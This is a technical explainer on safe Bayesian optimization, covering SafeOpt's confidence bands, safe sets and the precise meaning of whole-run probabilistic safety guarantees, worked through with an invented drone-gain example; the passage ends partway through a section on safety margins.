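# High-probability safety over a whole sequence of noisy experiments

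## Choosing experiments when some settings are unsafe

Safe Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for tuning a real system by experiment when some settings could do harm. A program proposes a setting, the system runs with it and returns a noisy measurement, and the program uses all the measurements so far to choose the next setting. Ordinary Bayesian optimization uses the same loop but aims only to find a good setting in few trials. The safe version must also avoid settings whose value is below a fixed limit in every trial, even though nobody knows beforehand which settings those are.

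In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) posed the problem in this form and introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that many later methods build on. One of their applications was the electrical stimulation of injured spinal cords, where a good electrode pattern activates the leg muscles and a bad one is often painful and hinders rehabilitation. Others have since used such methods to tune the flight controllers of four-rotor drones, the magnets of particle accelerators and, in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), telecommunications antennas.

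### The problem

There is a set of possible settings and an unknown function f that gives each setting x a number, the larger the better. In experiment t the algorithm chooses a setting x_t and observes

y_t = f(x_t) + n_t,

where n_t is the measurement noise of that experiment. The algorithm is looking for the setting with the largest f. All the while it has to keep

f(x_t) ≥ h for every t,

where h is the safety threshold. The threshold need not mark the edge of physical damage. When *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) took on the Swiss free electron laser, one of the limits was a floor under the pulse energy, which has to stay up while people are using the beam.

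In this first formulation, one function f measures both quality and safety. Many applications use separate functions. For example, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, tune an electric motor with one function for performance and a separate function and threshold for each safety limit. The same reasoning applies to each limit, so a single f is enough to explain it.

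Without further information, the algorithm cannot guarantee safety, because any untested setting might be unsafe, including the first. So it also receives a seed set of one or more settings already known to be safe. In practice these tend to be the settings the system already uses, such as the antenna configuration in service or a flight controller that performs poorly but keeps the aircraft in the air. The algorithm must also assume that f has similar values at similar settings, so that it can use measurements at the seed settings to learn about nearby ones.

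Requiring every experiment to be safe is stricter than the usual constraint in optimization, which only the final answer has to satisfy. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with overshoot, the distance by which a controlled system goes past its target. A constrained method may try controllers that overshoot too far as long as the one it returns does not, whereas a safe method may not try any such controller.

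Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, worked on a Swiss proton accelerator with 224 monitored signals. The signals have limits because beam losses can damage the machine. A single signal over its limit can make the protection system cut the beam, and restarting takes time. Nelder–Mead, a standard search method that ignores these limits, caused a cut at step 12, and Bayesian optimization without the safety restriction caused one at step 19.

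In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues prefer a method that allows a few crashes over the stricter rule when a crash only wastes a trial. Such a method can explore more aggressively and may find a better setting.

### A drone with one gain

As an invented example, an engineer wants to tune one gain of a drone's position controller, which sets how hard the drone reacts when it is away from its target. The 26 candidate settings run from 0.5 to 3.0 in steps of 0.1. Each experiment is a short flight to a point a metre away, scored from the flight log. A score below zero means the drone swings so widely that it could hit something, so the safety threshold is h = 0. The drone has flown for months with a gain of 1.0, so the seed set contains just that setting. Air currents and small differences in the starting position add normally distributed noise to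 the score, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

The engineer does not know the underlying score. It is 1.15 at the seed, rises to 1.41 at a gain of 1.4, and then falls to 0.18 at 2.3, −0.03 at 2.4 and −0.84 at 3.0. Seven of the 26 gains are unsafe, and the best gain is close to the seed.

The case is a simplified version of a real experiment. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned two gains of a commercial quadrotor, starting from a pair that was stable but performed poorly. They point out that the threshold has to be somewhat below the starting controller's performance. If the two are equal, the algorithm has no margin to certify even the nearest neighbour, and the search never leaves the starting pair. They set the threshold at 95% of the starting controller's cost. The drone here has a margin of 1.15.

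### From measurements to a band

SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process to estimate f at every setting and to measure how wrong each estimate might be. The Gaussian process treats the unknown values of f at all the settings as random variables with a joint normal distribution. Before any data are collected, each value has mean zero, which we can assume without loss of generality, and the covariance between the values at two settings x and x' is k(x, x').

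The function k is the kernel. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describe it as a measure of the similarity of two inputs. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖² / γ²),

which equals 1 when the two settings coincide and fades towards 0 as they move apart. The length γ sets how fast. With γ = 1 for the drone, gains 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.99, gains 0.5 apart 0.78, and gains 2 apart only 0.02. This kernel implies a very smooth f. For their quadrotor Berkenkamp and colleagues preferred a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, and a length of 0.05, because they expected performance to change a great deal when a gain moved by 0.05 to 0.1.

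After t experiments the model has a new mean and a new standard deviation at every setting:

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ Y_t

σ_t(x)² = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x)

Here Y_t is the list of the t measured outcomes, k_t(x) is the list of kernel values between x and the t tested settings, K_t is the t-by-t table of kernel values among the tested settings, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the noise variance that the model assumes. The estimate μ_t(x) is a weighted sum of the measured outcomes. The standard deviation σ_t(x) depends on which settings were tested but not on the outcomes, so a surprising result changes the estimate but not the stated uncertainty.

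With a single measurement the formulas shrink to something one can check by hand. Suppose that the first flight, at the seed gain of 1.0, scores 1.2. With λ = 0.01,

μ_1(x) = 1.2 · k(x, 1.0) / 1.01 and σ_1(x)² = 1 − k(x, 1.0)² / 1.01.

The confidence band runs from μ_t(x) − β·σ_t(x) to μ_t(x) + β·σ_t(x), where β is the width multiplier. (Sui and colleagues write this multiplier as √β.) Determining how large β must be for a safety guarantee to hold requires a separate proof. For illustration, we can use 2, the value Berkenkamp and colleagues used in their flights.

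| Gain | Estimate | Standard deviation | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.19 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 1.39 |
| 1.1 | 1.18 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.52 |
| 1.2 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 1.73 |
| 1.3 | 1.09 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 1.92 |
| 1.4 | 1.01 | 0.53 | −0.05 | 2.07 |
| 2.4 | 0.17 | 0.99 | −1.81 | 2.15 |

Before the first flight, the band was −2 to 2 at every gain. The model alone could not have certified any gain as safe, so the seed has to come from outside the model. One flight narrows the band sharply at a gain of 1.0, usefully up to about 1.3, and hardly at all at 2.4.

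### How wild the function may be

The band is useful only if f behaves roughly as the kernel suggests. As Fiedler and colleagues stress, SafeOpt's analysis treats f as one fixed function, not a random draw from the Gaussian process, and only the data are random. The analysis therefore uses the RKHS norm to rule out erratic functions.

Every kernel comes with its own collection of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The basic members are weighted sums of kernel bumps,

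f(x) = a_1·k(x, c_1) + … + a_m·k(x, c_m),

and the rest are limits of such sums. The squared norm ‖f‖² of a basic member is the sum of a_i·a_j·k(c_i, c_j) over all pairs i and j. The drone's hidden score is a function of this kind, with two bumps: f(x) = 1.5·k(x, 1.5) − k(x, 3). Its squared norm is 1.5² + 1² − 2·1.5·k(1.5, 3), or about 2.93, so its norm is 1.71. An engineer who assumes an upper limit of B = 2 is right, with a little to spare.

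The norm limits how large f can get and how fast it can change. Kanagawa and colleagues derive the inequality |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖·√k(x, x), which for the drone means that no gain can score above 2 or below −2. A function that rises and falls within a short distance needs large weights of opposite sign on neighbouring bumps, so its norm is large. But an engineer can't measure B with an instrument, and its value is meaningful only for a particular kernel.

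The second assumption is more tangible. A function has Lipschitz constant L if

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ L·d(x, x')

for all pairs of settings, where d is the distance between them. For the drone, L = 3 says that turning the gain by 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.3. The two assumptions overlap. With the squared-exponential kernel and γ = 1, a norm of at most B limits the slope to √2·B, which is 2.83 for B = 2, so L = 3 already follows. (The steepest slope of the hidden score is about 2.1.) SafeOpt nevertheless takes L as a separate input, because it uses L directly to decide which untested settings are safe.

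### One step of SafeOpt

At the start of each step, SafeOpt computes the interval μ_t(x) ± β·σ_t(x) for every setting x and intersects it with the intervals from earlier steps, so the lower limit ℓ_t(x) never decreases and the upper limit u_t(x) never increases.

From the lower limits it works out the safe set. A setting x' counts as safe if some x in the previous safe set satisfies

ℓ_t(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ h.

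To decide whether x' is safe, we start from the lowest value of f that the band allows at x, assume f falls at the maximum rate all the way to x', and check that it still ends above the threshold. After the first flight, the lower limit on the drone's score at gain 1.0 is 0.99. If the score fell at the maximum rate of 3 per unit of gain, it would reach zero at a distance of 0.33. The safe set therefore grows from the single gain 1.0 to the seven gains from 0.7 to 1.3, six of which the engineer has never flown.

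The algorithm may now try any setting in the safe set, but it considers only those that could provide useful information. Possible maximizers are the safe settings whose upper limit is at least as high as the best lower limit in the safe set. If the band is right, no other safe setting can be the best. Possible expanders are the safe settings that might enlarge the safe set. SafeOpt counts x as a possible expander if u_t(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ h for at least one x' outside the safe set, which means that a result at x's upper limit would certify x' as safe. After one flight, all seven gains belong to both groups.

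Among the maximizers and expanders, SafeOpt picks the setting with the widest band. For the drone, gains of 0.7 and 1.3 tie, each with a band 1.66 wide. Suppose it tries 1.3 and the flight scores 1.35. The band there shrinks to between 1.14 and 1.53, the limits at nearby gains tighten too, and the safe set now runs from 0.6 to 1.6, which includes the best gain, 1.4. The algorithm cannot detect this, and it next tries 0.6 because that gain has the widest band in the safe set, even though its estimate is the lowest.

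To test whether such seemingly wasteful flights are needed, Sui and colleagues tried a greedier rule. It picks the safe setting with the highest upper limit, as is usual in Bayesian optimization. On average it ended further from the optimum. In some runs it got stuck because it never tried mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set, which were the only way to reach a better region.

Repeated steps expand the safe set until the margin is too small to certify another setting. For the drone, the score at 2.2 is 0.39, enough to certify 2.3. The score at 2.3 is only 0.18, and one more step could lower it by as much as 0.3, so 2.4 stays outside the safe set however often the drone flies. The search would also stop at a narrow band of unsafe gains, even if there were an excellent region beyond it. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best setting reachable from the seed in certified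 steps when f is known only to within some accuracy ε, rather than with the overall maximum of f. They prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt comes within ε of that setting's score while trying only safe settings.

Berkenkamp and colleagues later dropped the Lipschitz constant, which they saw as one more number to tune, and instead certified a setting when its own lower limit was above the threshold. This makes no difference to the drone's first step. In the table, 1.3 has a lower limit of 0.25 and passes, while 1.4 has a lower limit of −0.05 and just fails. In general, though, the two rules disagree, and the new one relies entirely on the model.

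### How it has fared

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt in simulations with functions drawn from the model it assumes. They found that SafeOpt very rarely chose a setting with a value below the threshold, whereas GP-UCB, an ordinary Bayesian optimizer, did so regularly. They found the same pattern in recorded muscle responses to 351 stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries.

The next test of SafeOpt was on hardware, a quadrotor with 10,000 candidate pairs of gains. Some pairs would certainly have crashed it, and an ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have started with an unstable pair. In 30 flights, SafeOpt tried no pair that performed below the threshold, and it found a fast, smooth controller. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, split the procedure into two stages, first expanding the safe set and then optimizing inside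 it. They used this version, StageOpt, to choose stimulation patterns for a tetraplegic patient who was practising gripping. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, StageOpt chose no unsafe pattern and found patterns that worked better than the physicians' best choice.

These results show that the approach can work on real equipment and with a real patient, but they are much weaker evidence for any particular probability of staying safe. Thirty experiments with one quadrotor make up only one run, and a method that broke the limit in half of its runs would still have a 50% chance of completing a single run safely.

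## What a guarantee over the whole run says

A whole-run guarantee is a statement about how often runs succeed. For a failure probability δ, it reads

P( f(x_t) ≥ h for all t ≥ 1 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

If δ = 0.05 and the engineer could tune the same drone 1,000 times, each time from the same seed but with fresh gusts of air, at most 50 runs on average would contain an unsafe flight. A run counts as one failure whether it contains one unsafe flight or twenty. Because δ is only an upper limit, the true average could be 3, or 0.

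*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which extends SafeOpt to several safety limits, sets the same requirement "over the entire sequence of experiments". A run then succeeds only if every experiment respects every limit.

### The noise is random, the drone is not

Because f is fixed in SafeOpt's analysis, the probability in this formula comes from the measurement noise. The threshold, the seed set, the kernel and the rule by which the algorithm chooses are fixed as well. (Some algorithms also draw random numbers of their own, which adds a second source of chance.)

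The settings x_t are still random, because the noise affects which settings SafeOpt chooses. After a first flight that scored 1.2, the drone's safe set covered gains from 0.7 to 1.3, and SafeOpt chose one of the two ends for the second flight. If a gust had lowered the first flight's score to 1.0, the lower limit at the seed would have been 0.79 instead of 0.99. The safe set would then have covered gains from 0.8 to 1.2, and the second flight would have used a different gain. From then on, the two runs would collect different data, and their settings would diverge further.

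A gain of 2.4 is unsafe in every run because its underlying score is fixed at −0.03. Whether the algorithm ever tries it depends on the noise, which varies from run to run.

### Why "for all t" stands inside the probability

Moving three words changes the meaning of the guarantee:

P( for all t, f(x_t) ≥ h ) ≥ 1 − δ

for all t, P( f(x_t) ≥ h ) ≥ 1 − δ

The lower line is a per-step guarantee, and it can hold even when every run fails. For example, if a method makes 20 flights and exactly one is unsafe, with the noise making each flight equally likely to be that one, then each flight is safe with probability 0.95. The lower line holds with δ = 0.05, yet the probability that all 20 flights are safe is zero.

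The same distinction applies to confidence intervals. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) starts from online experiments in which a company compares two versions of a page and watches the results as visitors arrive. The usual 95% interval is valid for one sample size fixed in advance. If an analyst checks it again after every visitor, it has many chances to miss the true value, and the false alarm rate rises well above 5%. A confidence sequence avoids this problem with a series of intervals that contain the true value at all sample sizes simultaneously with probability 1 − α. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) identifies the position of "for all t" as the key difference between requiring coverage at a fixed sample size and requiring it at all sample sizes.

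Howard and colleagues also prove that a confidence sequence is equivalent to an interval that stays valid at any random time, even one picked with hindsight. The same argument applies to safety. Suppose an inspector who knows f reads the flight log after the run and picks the first unsafe flight, or flight 1 if there is none. Flight 1 uses the seed, so it is safe. The inspector's pick is therefore unsafe exactly when the run contains an unsafe flight, so a guarantee that covers the pick covers the whole run. A per-step guarantee covers only a flight number chosen before the run, such as the seventh.

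The engineer can therefore decide when to stop based on the results so far. Whether she ends the run after flight 12 because the score looks good enough or continues to flight 60 because it does not, the failure probability remains at most δ.

An engineer with batteries for only 30 flights gets a wider band because the formula also covers flight 10,000. Mathis and Waudby-Smith criticize confidence sequences in general for this, since a drug company can't enrol an unlimited number of patients. Their alternative is tighter because it holds only up to a chosen horizon. However, its coverage is approximate and relies on large samples, so it does not transfer directly to a few dozen drone flights.

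### SafeOpt's lemma and SafeOpt's theorem

Anyone who looks up the guarantee in the original SafeOpt paper finds two statements that do not quite match. In Lemma 1, Sui and colleagues say that f(x) lies within the limits ℓ_t(x) and u_t(x), and they put "for all t ≥ 1, and all x ∈ D" (D is the set of all settings) ahead of "with probability at least 1 − δ". Read literally, the lemma makes a separate statement for each step and each setting. Theorem 1 is about the whole run. It lists two results and says that they "jointly hold" with probability at least 1 − δ:

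- f(x_t) ≥ h for all t ≥ 1;
- from some step t* on, the setting that SafeOpt would recommend is within ε of the best safely reachable one.

The theorem needs more than the literal lemma provides, though the gap is not quite where one would expect it.

For the steps, the order of the words turns out to be harmless. SafeOpt's intervals are nested, each inside the earlier ones, so if f(x) is in the fiftieth interval for a setting, it is in the previous 49 too. The probability that the first 50 intervals are all correct is therefore the same as the probability that the fiftieth is correct, and the same holds for any other step. (For intervals without this nesting, the order would matter.)

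It matters whether the guarantee covers all settings together or each one separately. With δ = 0.01, the lemma as literally stated allows the band to be wrong at each of the drone's 26 gains in 1% of runs. If these errors all fall in different runs, 26% of runs have a wrong band somewhere. The engineer also can't rely on SafeOpt to avoid the errors, because it certifies new settings where the lower limit is high, and that can happen either because f is high or because noise has pushed the limit up.

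The theorem requires a band that is correct everywhere at once, and Sui and colleagues have one. They take their lemma from Theorem 6 of *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009), which puts both "for all steps" and "for all settings" inside the probability. The lemma is loosely worded, but the result behind it is strong enough. Later papers are worded more carefully. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) states that all certified settings are safe with probability at least 1 − δ, "jointly" over settings and iterations, and Fiedler and colleagues write both conditions inside the probability.

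### When the band is correct

Call the band correct in a run if ℓ_t(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ u_t(x) at every setting and every step. Suppose that it is, and that SafeOpt certifies a new setting x' from a setting x. Then

f(x') ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ ℓ_t(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ h.

The three inequalities use, in order, the Lipschitz constant, the correct band and the certification rule. Every certified setting is therefore safe, and SafeOpt tries only certified settings.

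Chance enters this argument only through whether the band is correct. If the band is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, the whole-run guarantee follows. Proving that probability bound is hard, and a later section covers it.

The guarantee also holds whichever certified setting the algorithm picks. An engineer who distrusts SafeOpt's choice can fly with any other certified gain, as long as she chooses it using data she already has.

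Safety and near-optimality can share one δ because both follow from the same event, the correctness of the band. They therefore hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. If Sui and colleagues had proved each one separately with probability 1 − δ, the two together would be guaranteed only with probability 1 − 2δ.

But a run can have a wrong band without having an unsafe flight. If the upper limit at the drone's best gain, 1.4, is too low, SafeOpt may recommend a worse gain, but nothing dangerous happens. A lower limit that is 0.05 too high at a gain of 0.9 is also harmless, because the nearest unsafe gain is 1.5 away. So the share of runs with an unsafe flight is at most the share with a wrong band, and often smaller.

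### After the band has failed

The remaining runs make up at most a fraction δ of all runs, and the guarantee does not limit how many of their experiments are unsafe or how far below the threshold those experiments fall.

Two hypothetical methods each fail in 5% of their 30-flight runs. When the first fails, it makes one unsafe flight, at a gain of 2.4 and a score of −0.03. When the second fails, it flies at a gain of 3.0 from the second flight on, making 29 unsafe flights with a score of −0.84. The first averages 0.05 unsafe flights per run and the second 1.45. Both satisfy the whole-run guarantee with δ = 0.05, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how many flights in a failed run are unsafe or how far their scores fall below zero.

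SafeOpt's own failures can last. Suppose that unlucky noise raises the lower limit at 2.3 to 0.32, although the true score there is only 0.18. If the score falls by at most 0.3 between neighbouring gains, 2.4 looks safe, and SafeOpt certifies it. Further flights at 2.3 would bring the estimate back down, but the lower limit never decreases, so 2.4 stays certified until the end of the run, even if flights at 2.4 itself go badly. SafeOpt may still stop flying at 2.4, because that gain is not a candidate for the best score and counts as a possible expander only while its upper limit is at least 0.3.

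This happens because the intervals are nested. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* adopts nesting because its analysis requires a safe set that never shrinks, and later relaxes it. The safety argument above would work without nesting, since any lower limit that is correct at the current step certifies only safe settings. Nesting therefore adds no safety when the band is correct, and it prevents a certificate from being withdrawn in light of new data when the band is wrong.

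There is one limit on the damage, provided that L is right. If the lower limit at the certifying setting is too high by an amount e, then

f(x') ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x') = ℓ_t(x) − e − L·d(x, x') ≥ h − e.

If the band is wrong by e, a wrongly certified setting scores at most e below the threshold. In the example, e is 0.14, so the score at 2.4 could not have been lower than −0.14. But the guarantee does not limit e. In a failed run, the only lower bound left on the score comes from the norm. For the drone, with B = 2, that bound is −2.

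### One drone or a population of drones

So far the guarantee has held separately for every function f that meets the assumptions, which is the worst-case reading. Other authors use the same symbols for a weaker claim, in which f is random and the probability averages over f.

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, treat both the performance function and the safety function as random draws from Gaussian processes with known kernels. Their band contains both functions at all settings and all steps with probability at least 1 − δ. "For all t" is inside, as it should be, but the draw of the functions is now part of the chance. If q(f) is the share of runs that fail when the function is f, the worst-case guarantee is

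q(f) ≤ δ for every f that meets the assumptions,

while the average guarantee is

average of q(f) over the prior ≤ δ,

where the prior is the Gaussian process before any data.

Srinivas and colleagues analysed ordinary Bayesian optimization under both assumptions and pointed out that neither the worst-case guarantee nor the average-case one includes the other. Functions drawn from a Gaussian process are rougher than the functions in its RKHS, and with probability 1 their RKHS norm is infinite, so the worst-case guarantee does not cover them.

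With 26 gains instead of a continuum, the norm is finite but still large. The squared norm of a random draw, computed from its values at n settings, follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. For the drone it averages 26, which corresponds to a norm of about 5. The engineer assumed a norm of at most 2, which would have a probability of about two in ten million if the score were a random draw from her model. The drone's hidden score has a norm of 1.71, much smaller than that of almost any draw from the prior.

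Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt in simulations with functions drawn from the model on a grid of 2,500 settings. The average squared norm of such functions is 2,500. Unsafe choices were rare in these simulations, which supports the average reading. This is weaker evidence for the worst-case theorem, which would need a very large B to cover such functions.

Now take a function that the prior considers unlikely. A second drone has the score

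f(x) = 3·k(x, 1.0) − 3·k(x, 1.5),

which falls from 0.66 at a gain of 1.0 to −0.66 at 1.5. All gains from 1.3 up are unsafe. Its norm is just under 2 and its slope stays below 3, so this drone satisfies the engineer's assumptions, and the worst-case guarantee applies to it in full. At most 5% of its runs contain an unsafe flight. How likely the prior considers such a drone doesn't enter the calculation.

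Under the prior, the difference between the scores at 1.0 and 1.5 has a standard deviation of 0.67, and a drop of 1.33 or more has a probability of 2.3%. A method could therefore fail in every run on every drone with a drop that large, never fail on any other, and still satisfy the average guarantee with δ = 0.05. That guarantee would not protect the owner of the second drone.

A worst-case guarantee can also exclude cases that the average guarantee includes. For example, a drone whose score has a norm of 5 is quite typical of the prior, so the average guarantee includes it, but a worst-case guarantee with B = 2 does not apply to it.

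Fiedler and colleagues consider bounds for random functions unsuitable for SafeOpt, because its user faces a single function. This seems right for a single expensive machine or a single patient, since a method that is safe for most patients may still harm this one. But a factory that tunes 10,000 drones of the same model has a real population. If the prior describes that population well, the average guarantee limits the number of drones with a failed run, which may be what the factory wants to know.

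The case for the average reading is mostly practical. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, argue that a tight upper limit on the norm is very hard to obtain. They replace it with a distribution from which a computer can draw complete functions. After each experiment, the computer draws many functions consistent with the data, and the band runs from the lowest to the highest at every setting. This works even for functions with jumps, which the usual kernels handle badly. However, the guarantee depends on the chosen distribution, and Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that they give up the worst-case guarantee.

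Their safety theorem is weaker in a second respect, because it applies to each step separately rather than to the whole run. At any given step, with confidence at least 1 − κ, the next setting is safe with probability at least 1 − ν. Here κ covers the chance that the computer draws an unrepresentative collection of functions, and ν covers the chance that the true function leaves the band even though the collection is good. In their experiments κ was 0.001 and ν was 0.1. They tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 20 iterations without a violation, which is better than the theorem alone would suggest.

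### Is the next experiment safe?

In the middle of a run, the engineer would probably want to know how likely the next flight is to be safe, given the measurements so far. If f is fixed and the rule is deterministic, this probability is always 0 or 1.

The rule turns the data into a setting. Once the data are known, so is x_{t+1}, and f(x_{t+1}) is a definite number that is either at least h or below it. The noise of the next flight has no influence on this, because it affects only the measured outcome. In symbols,

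P( f(x_{t+1}) ≥ h | data up to step t ) is either 0 or 1.

The probability 1 − δ applies only on average over all the data the run might have produced. Suppose SafeOpt is about to fly at a gain of 2.3, where the lower limit will be the measured score minus 0.2. It will then certify the unsafe gain 2.4 if the measured score is at least 0.5. The underlying score is 0.18, so this would take an upward error of 0.32, or 3.2 standard deviations of the noise. Before the flight, the probability of such an error is about 0.0007. After the flight, the measured score is known, and 2.4 is either outside the safe set, as with a score of 0.24, or wrongly inside it, as with 0.52.

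Under the average reading, f remains uncertain after the data are in, and intermediate probabilities make sense. Srinivas and colleagues use this in their proof for random functions. Given the data, the past settings are no longer random, and f(x) has a normal distribution with the model's mean and standard deviation. After the drone's first flight, with its score of 1.2, the two readings give these probabilities that a gain is safe:

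| Gain | Underlying score | f fixed | f drawn from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.39 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 1.4 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 2.4 | −0.03 | 0 | 0.57 |

The engineer can compute the last column but not the column for a fixed f, which requires knowing f. The fixed-f column is correct whatever the prior, whereas the accuracy of the last column depends on the prior.

Even when f is fixed, a rule that makes random choices can give the next experiment a probability of being safe that is strictly between 0 and 1. If the rule tosses a fair coin to choose between one safe and one unsafe setting, that probability is 1/2.

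So the engineer can't apply the 95% figure to a particular flight in the middle of a run. Before the first flight, the figure correctly describes the procedure she is about to start. But if the flight at a gain of 2.3 then scores 0.52, SafeOpt certifies a gain of 2.4, which has zero chance of being safe. She can't tell, because a good drone might also have scored 0.52 at 2.3.

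## Whether the underlying value or the measured outcome must be safe

So far, an experiment has counted as safe when f(x_t) ≥ h. One could instead require the measured outcome to stay above the threshold:

y_t = f(x_t) + n_t ≥ h for every t.

For the drone, the same flight can be safe under one requirement and unsafe under the other. A gain of 2.3 has an underlying score of 0.18, so SafeOpt is right to certify it. But the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and it pushes the measured score below zero in nearly 4% of flights at this gain. In 20 such flights, the chance of at least one negative measurement is about one half, and the run would still count as a success under the whole-run guarantee. At a gain of 2.4, the underlying score is −0.03, so every flight is a violation, yet almost 40% of them have measured scores above zero.

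Papers often conflate the underlying value with the measured outcome. In their introduction, Sui and colleagues describe applications where it is "unacceptable to ever incur low rewards", referring to random rewards, but their formal problem limits only f, the expected reward. Stenger and colleagues define safe Bayesian optimization with a constraint on the "noisy realization" in each experiment, with no probability attached. For constrained optimization, where only the final setting has to be acceptable, they require that setting to meet the limit with at least a chosen probability, because a controlled system behaves randomly. No setting can guarantee a safe outcome under normally distributed noise, so their safe version, taken literally, is unattainable. SafeOpt, which they present as the most popular approach to safe Bayesian optimization, uses a confidence band for the unknown function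 that does not cover the noise of the next experiment.

### What the noise stands for

Whether this matters in practice depends on where the noise comes from. Take a chemical reactor that must stay below a critical temperature. If the thermometer reads three degrees too high, the error makes f harder to learn, and the confidence band has to allow for that, but the reactor is no hotter. If the raw material arrives warmer than usual, the reactor itself gets hotter, and it can overheat even though its average temperature is acceptable.

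*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) treats noise purely as an error in the reading. With exact readings, an algorithm can count its own violations and keep them below a set fraction of the run. Noise makes that count uncertain, so the limit on the fraction has to hold only with a chosen probability. In both cases, a violation is a setting whose underlying value is on the wrong side of the threshold, whatever the reading.

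In controller tuning, much of the noise is real variation. Stenger and colleagues list random disturbances and the initial state as sources, and the gusts that hit the drone are one example. Patients also vary from day to day, so a stimulation pattern that is tolerable on average may hurt on a bad day. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, describe a trial of a blood pressure drug in which each patient should do about as well as under standard care. They allow a small violation rate, such as 1%, because the trial can't ensure this for everyone.

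An experiment's settings can also vary from what was intended. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development* (Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues, 2026), the recipe a bioreactor receives can differ from the one the algorithm proposed, so a recipe that is safe as proposed may be unsafe as carried out.

A false reading can do harm. On the Swiss proton accelerator, a faulty sensor could make the protection system cut the beam, just as a real beam loss could.

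Many experiments have both noise from real variation and noise from measurement. Suppose that gusts contribute a standard deviation of 0.08 to the drone's score and the position sensor contributes 0.06. The squares add, so the total standard deviation is 0.1, but only the gusts can make the drone hit something. Repeated flights won't show how much each source contributes, because both change from flight to flight. The engineer would have to test the sensor separately, for example by moving the drone along a known path. The calculations below treat all the noise as real variation, which is the cautious choice if she hasn't tested the sensor.

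### Three standard deviations above the threshold

Suppose that every experiment in a run has an underlying value exactly three standard deviations above the threshold, and that the noise is normal and independent from one experiment to the next. An outcome is bad when the noise falls below −3 standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.135%. The chance of at least one bad outcome in N experiments is

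1 − (1 − 0.00135)^N.

The last column of the table turns the question round and gives the margin, in standard deviations, that would keep this chance at 5%.

| Experiments | Chance of a bad outcome with a margin of 3 | Margin for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135% | 1.64 |
| 30 | 4.0% | 2.93 |
| 100 | 12.6% | 3.28 |
| 1,000 | 74% | 3.88 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 4.41 |

The underlying value is certain to stay safe in all of these runs, so a guarantee about f alone is little help in predicting how many bad outcomes a long run will produce.

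If the noise is unbounded, a bad outcome is almost certain in an endless run. Suppose the underlying value is never more than M above the threshold, and let p be the probability that the noise falls below −M. Under normal noise, p is positive, though it may be tiny. Whatever setting the algorithm chooses, the next outcome is bad with probability at least p, because the new noise is independent of everything earlier. The chance that N outcomes in a row are all good is at most (1 − p)^N, which goes to zero as N grows. SafeOpt's assumptions imply that such an M exists, because bounding the norm of f also bounds its values. The theorem's guarantee "for all t ≥ 1" therefore can't carry over to outcomes when the noise is unbounded.

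The distinction matters less when the margin is large. The drone's best gain is 14 standard deviations above the threshold, so under the normal model the engineer would wait more than 10^44 flights, on average, for a measurement below it. At three standard deviations, the average wait would be 741 flights.

There are three ways to get a guarantee on outcomes. The run can have a fixed maximum length, as in the table. The noise can be bounded, so that if no gust can lower the score by more than b, a margin of b is enough for a run of any length. Or the margin can grow during the run, fast enough that the chances of a bad outcome at each step have a small sum. If f is bounded, though, a growing margin eventually rules out every setting.

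Sui and colleagues already assume bounded noise in their safety theorem. If the noise never exceeds σ₀ in magnitude, an engineer can run SafeOpt with the threshold h + σ₀ in place of h. Every measured outcome is then at least h whenever the confidence band is correct, so the guarantee covers a run of any length with the same δ. This requires knowing a bound on the noise, which is difficult when the noise comes from gusts of wind.

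### What a margin costs

If the noise is normal with a known standard deviation σ, a margin is easy to add. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Adaptive Active Learning of Unknown Constraints* (2023) converts a probability requirement on the noisy value into an ordinary limit on the underlying value by shifting the threshold. For a 95% chance that all outcomes of 100 experiments are good, the threshold h becomes h + 3.28σ.

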